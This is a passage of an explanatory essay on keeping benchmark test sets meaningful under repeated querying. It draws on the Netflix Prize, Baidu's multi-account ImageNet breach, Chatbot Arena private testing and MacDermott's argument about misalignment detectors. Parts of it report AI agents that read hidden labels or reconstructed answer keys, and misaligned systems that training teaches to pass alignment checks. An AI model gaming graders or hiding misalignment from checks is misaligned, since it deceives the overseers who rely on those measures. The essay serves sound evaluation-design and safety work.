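The Ladder and similar rules limit what each reply reveals, but an owner can also limit the number of replies. The gain from a majority-vote attack depends on the number of queries per test question, so halving the number of queries allowed protects against it as much as doubling the number of test questions.

### Budgets and waiting periods

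An owner can cap the total number of queries or impose a cooldown, a minimum wait between them. A cooldown limits the total only if the contest ends. In 2006, the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars to the first team to predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The original rules (Netflix, 2006) made each team wait a week between submissions, which would have allowed about 260 over the planned five years. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* reports that teams could later submit once a day. The contest lasted almost three years, long enough for about 1,000 daily submissions. According to IEEE Spectrum, the limit was there because every score reveals information about the hidden ratings.

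Query budgets prevent people from reconstructing the answer key more effectively than they prevent gains from luck. On the earlier test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, a hundred exact scores carry at most about 1,330 bits, too few to reliably recover all 10,000 bits of a random key. The gain from luck falls much more slowly as the budget shrinks, and the only cap that suppressed the exploits of Wen and colleagues' agents was too strict for most honest development.

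### One team with thirty accounts

A submission limit also has to cover all the accounts whose scores one person can pool. On the same 10,000-question test, two submissions a week from one account for a year would bring a majority vote to about 53%. Someone who pooled the scores from 30 such accounts would have 3,120 submissions and could reach 67%.

The ImageNet contest allowed two submissions a week, a limit that a team from the Chinese company Baidu broke. According to a notice from ImageNet (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, including more than 40 in five days. One account could have made about 48 over the whole period. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%.

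The extra submissions probably gained little through luck alone. On a test of 100,000 images, the standard error at that error rate is about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good, unrelated models would look about 0.18 points better than it was, and the best of 48 about 0.15 points better. Versions of one system make many of the same mistakes, so the real figures would be smaller. The organisers also pointed out that the team could use test scores to decide which methods to develop further. Nobody has measured how much that contributed.

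The organisers declared the results not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the team not to submit entries for 12 months. They were concerned that new entries, including those for other tasks that shared some of the data, would build on what the team had already learned. The team apologised for exceeding the limit. Baidu then held an inquiry and dismissed Ren Wu, who had signed the apology. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

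The team argued that the limit applied to each person, which by its count allowed five authors about 260 submissions. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* reports this defence and objects that such a rule would reward large groups for adding collaborators. Netflix's rules had the same weakness, since they let one person belong to several teams. The blog post *Netflix* (2007) noted that the teams in first and second place were called BellKor and KorBell, and suggested that the daily limit might be the reason for the second name.

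Checking identities makes it harder to open spare accounts, but users lose their anonymity. It also can't stop separate teams from pooling what they have learned. The Ensemble, the runner-up in the Netflix contest, was formed from many teams that had each used their own allowance. Limiting access is much harder when a service has to stay open to anonymous visitors, as Google's dispute with SerpApi shows.

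### A private score for the final result

Netflix also hid one of each team's two scores. Teams predicted about 2.8 million ratings, which Netflix had randomly split into a "quiz" half and a "test" half without revealing which ratings were in which half. It published each team's score on the quiz half and used the test half to award the prizes. The score was the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of a prediction error, so lower was better. The figures below come from the contest rules and *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012).

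| Entry | Quiz half, public | Test half, private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinematch, before the contest | 0.9514 | 0.9525 | 0.0011 |
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, 2009 | 0.8554 | 0.8567 | 0.0013 |
| The Ensemble, 2009 | 0.8553 | 0.8567 | 0.0014 |

Cinematch had used no feedback from the quiz half, so its difference of 0.0011 suggests that the test half was slightly harder. Subtracting that leaves 0.0002 or 0.0003 as a rough estimate of how much the leaders had overfitted, compared with a total improvement of about 0.096. Even that could be due to chance or rounding.

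The private score still affected who won. The Ensemble led on the quiz half but tied with BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos on the test half, to the four decimal places that counted. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the million dollars because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

The winners had used the public scores for more than choosing their best entry. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, list "linear quiz blending" among the methods they used to combine many sets of predictions. The quiz scores contain enough information to do this. If p is a prediction and r is the hidden rating, then

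RMSE² = average of p² − 2 × average of (p × r) + average of r².

A team can estimate the first term from its own predictions and work out the last by submitting the same rating for every film, such as all 3s and then all 4s. That leaves the average of p × r, which the team can use in a standard regression to calculate the weight for each set of predictions. Fitting 100 weights to 1.4 million ratings in this way creates an expected gap of less than 0.0001, so the size of the quiz set made the practice nearly harmless.

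Kaggle divides its test sets the same way. According to University of Edinburgh course notes, others later adopted the Netflix contest's leaderboard design and submission limits. The private score reveals overfitting but does not prevent it, as Whitehill's fall in the final ranking of the cervical-scan contest showed.

A private score is reliable because entrants fix their submissions before they see it, so the ordinary union bound applies. An organiser that reuses the private cases in next year's contest loses this guarantee, because entrants can learn from the published results.

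### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Withholding a score from the public has a different effect if the optimiser can see it. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, lets visitors ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. Visitors constantly supply new questions, so there is no fixed answer key to reconstruct, but a score based on a limited number of votes still contains some luck.

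Developers could test several unreleased versions of a model privately, then release the one with the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

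To test the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the benefit of testing more versions, but their figures conflict. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

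Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the scores of the two identical copies differed no more than expected by chance. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this benefit would disappear as new votes arrived. It also said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions.

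Part of the disagreement comes from combining two kinds of gain, the first of which is luck. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about ten, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error would be about six points, and the best of 50 would score roughly 14 points too high, close to Arena's estimate.

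The second gain comes from real differences between versions, so further votes will not remove it. Choosing the visitors' favourite version is progress only to the extent that their votes measure what the developer's users need. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models meet millions of people's preferences. But a model can also become specialised to the leaderboard. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 it had customised for human preference. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made this clearer.

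Singh and colleagues tested for specialisation by training models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data in the training set from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show the same gain in human votes.

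Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received less than a third. Private testing adds to the imbalance because developers collect more questions from visitors with each extra version they test.

They recommended publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena's rules of April 2026 do neither. According to Arena, developers may still test several versions and withdraw an unreleased one, but several other rules have become clearer or stricter:

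- If a model collected votes before its release, its score stays "preliminary" until it has enough new ones.
- Developers cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score.
- A developer that offers early public access through Arena must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.
- Arena keeps a public list of models it has retired from voting.

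New votes act as a fresh test set for the chosen version, so they remove the part of its score that came from luck. If Arena counts old and new votes equally, half of that luck remains when there are as many new votes as old ones. The new votes cannot show whether visitors reward the right qualities.

### Replacing the test cases

An owner with a fixed test can get a similar benefit by replacing its questions. Suppose the owner has 100,000 questions and expects 1,000 submissions. It could use a new set of 10,000 questions after every 100 submissions, or use all 100,000 throughout. A majority vote would reach about 53% either way, because the ratio of submissions to questions is the same. The larger test also measures honest submissions more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.5.

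Rotation is more useful when the owner can't predict how many queries will arrive, or when answers may leak. An optimiser that has recovered one key has to start again when the key changes. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* allows the final benchmark to be a sampler that generates cases from a random seed. The instructor could then draw the seed after students have handed in their work.

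Replacing the hidden test cases makes old and new scores harder to compare, because the new cases may be more difficult, as they probably were in the rebuilt ImageNet test. An owner can correct for this by running some old submissions on the new cases.

### Logs and separation

The ImageNet organisers connected the 30 accounts with the help of logs, but only after almost six months of submissions. Netflix's rules also gave a potential winner a week to hand over its source code and a description of its method, and required judges to confirm that the code could have produced the predictions. Such a check can catch a lookup table of recovered answers, which judges could not tell from a skilful method by its score alone.

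An auditor of an AI agent also needs a record of how the agent did the work. Shao and colleagues propose keeping the task's rules, the agent's actions, the submitted files and the grader's output. The record includes the files and web addresses the agent opened and a digital fingerprint of each submitted file, so that someone else can check the same evidence.

Outsiders can find problems too if enough data is public. Singh and colleagues analysed two million Arena votes, although they had to collect about 5,800 comparisons themselves to identify private models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks when a private organisation hides some or all of its evaluation process. But a live public log of every submission and its score would let each entrant learn from everyone else's queries, so an owner would do better to publish the log after retiring the test.

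To keep the optimiser from reading or altering the scorer, the owner stores the answers on a separate machine and accepts submissions through a limited interface. Without this separation, an agent may be able to read the labels directly, which makes a query budget largely ineffective. The owner also needs to limit feedback, because it can be used to reconstruct the hidden targets, as happened in *EdgeBench*. Separation makes debugging harder for honest users, who can't see why a submission failed.

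### Keeping one measure out of training

An owner needs a different measure of the aim to detect a proxy gap. That measure loses value if developers train systems to do well on it. Matt MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that a check is much more informative if developers use it only on finished systems.

His example concerns AI systems that may be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. One training idea in ten produces an aligned system, and the check passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, along with 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. A developer that discards failures and tries another idea at random would train 5.6 systems, on average, to get one that passes.

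If the developer instead rewards passing the check during training, MacDermott expects the chance of alignment to fall back to about 10%. He assumes that a misaligned system that fails the check needs only a small change to pass it while staying misaligned, so training may hide the misalignment without fixing it. He calls this probable, not certain, because it depends on how training responds to the new reward.

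The probability of passing limits how much selection can distort the result. For any fault,

chance of the fault among systems that pass ≤ chance among all systems / chance of passing.

Here 18% of systems pass, so selection can make a fault at most 5.6 times as common. A fault found in one system in 1,000 can affect at most 5.6 in 1,000 of those that pass. Training on the score at every step has no such limit, because it can produce systems that the original process almost never would. Redwood Research describes a similar precaution in reinforcement learning, where researchers limit the number of training steps against a reward model to keep the trained system from exploiting the reward model's flaws.

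Repeatedly rejecting systems and training new ones is still a form of optimisation. If ten misaligned systems take the check, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. MacDermott's calculation allows for such false passes, but it assumes that each idea has the same independent chance of working.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, calls that assumption very unrealistic because the ideas come from the same community and share many of the same weaknesses. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the developer's ideas work and that none do. The average is still 10%, and a system that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the developer keeps going until a system passes, that system's chance of being aligned is about 35%, because one will eventually pass even if no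 idea works. If the first pass comes after ten failures, the chance is about 19%. Developers should therefore record and report their failures.

MacDermott also acknowledges that developers normally use earlier results to decide what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random, which makes the check an adaptive query. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts still give them at most ten bits of information, far less than they would get from a numerical reward at each of thousands of training steps.

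The reply raises another objection, that training on the check could be worthwhile if it makes many more systems aligned. In odds form,

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the check × (pass rate of aligned systems / pass rate of misaligned systems).

In the original example, the odds that a system that passes is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance. If training on the check made every system pass, passing would no longer be evidence of alignment. The developer would still be better off if the same training raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to above 50%. Neither post tests this with real systems. The case for keeping a measure back is stronger when the developer needs to know how good a system is, because a check that every system has learned to pass can't be used to find that out.

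### The rules compared

| Access rule | Sampling gap | Reconstruction | Proxy gap | Cost to honest users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less feedback per query | Limits it | Slows it | No direct effect | Less guidance on what to improve | Proofs and simulated attacks on the Ladder and similar rules |
| Query budget or cooldown | Reduces it, but luck falls slowly | Slows it | Can reduce it by shortening the search | Fewer chances to test ideas and fix errors | Strong in theory; practical caps failed to stop the agents of Wen and colleagues |
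| Verified identity | Stops one user multiplying the budget | Same | No direct effect | Less anonymity, and disputes over who counts as a team | The breach reported by ImageNet; no controlled comparison |
| Private final score, used once | Exposes it | Exposes a copied public key | No effect | No feedback on the score that counts | Strong: Netflix's final scores and 120 Kaggle contests |
| New test cases | Resets it | Makes old answers useless | No effect if the cases are of the same kind | Less comparable scores and the expense of new cases | Statistical theory; the rebuilt ImageNet test shows the problem of comparability |
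| Logs open to audit | Can reveal heavy querying | Can reveal lookup tables | Can reveal shortcuts | Less privacy for people and methods | Individual cases, including those of Shao and colleagues |
| Separate scorer | Prevents training on hidden answers | Prevents direct reading, but not inference from scores | Prevents tampering, but does not correct a bad measure | Harder debugging | Many agents exploited labels they could read; no study isolates the effect of separation |
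| Different measure kept out of training | No direct effect | No direct effect | Can expose it | A second measure to build, and finished systems to discard | Probability calculations and reward-model experiments; MacDermott's proposal is untested |
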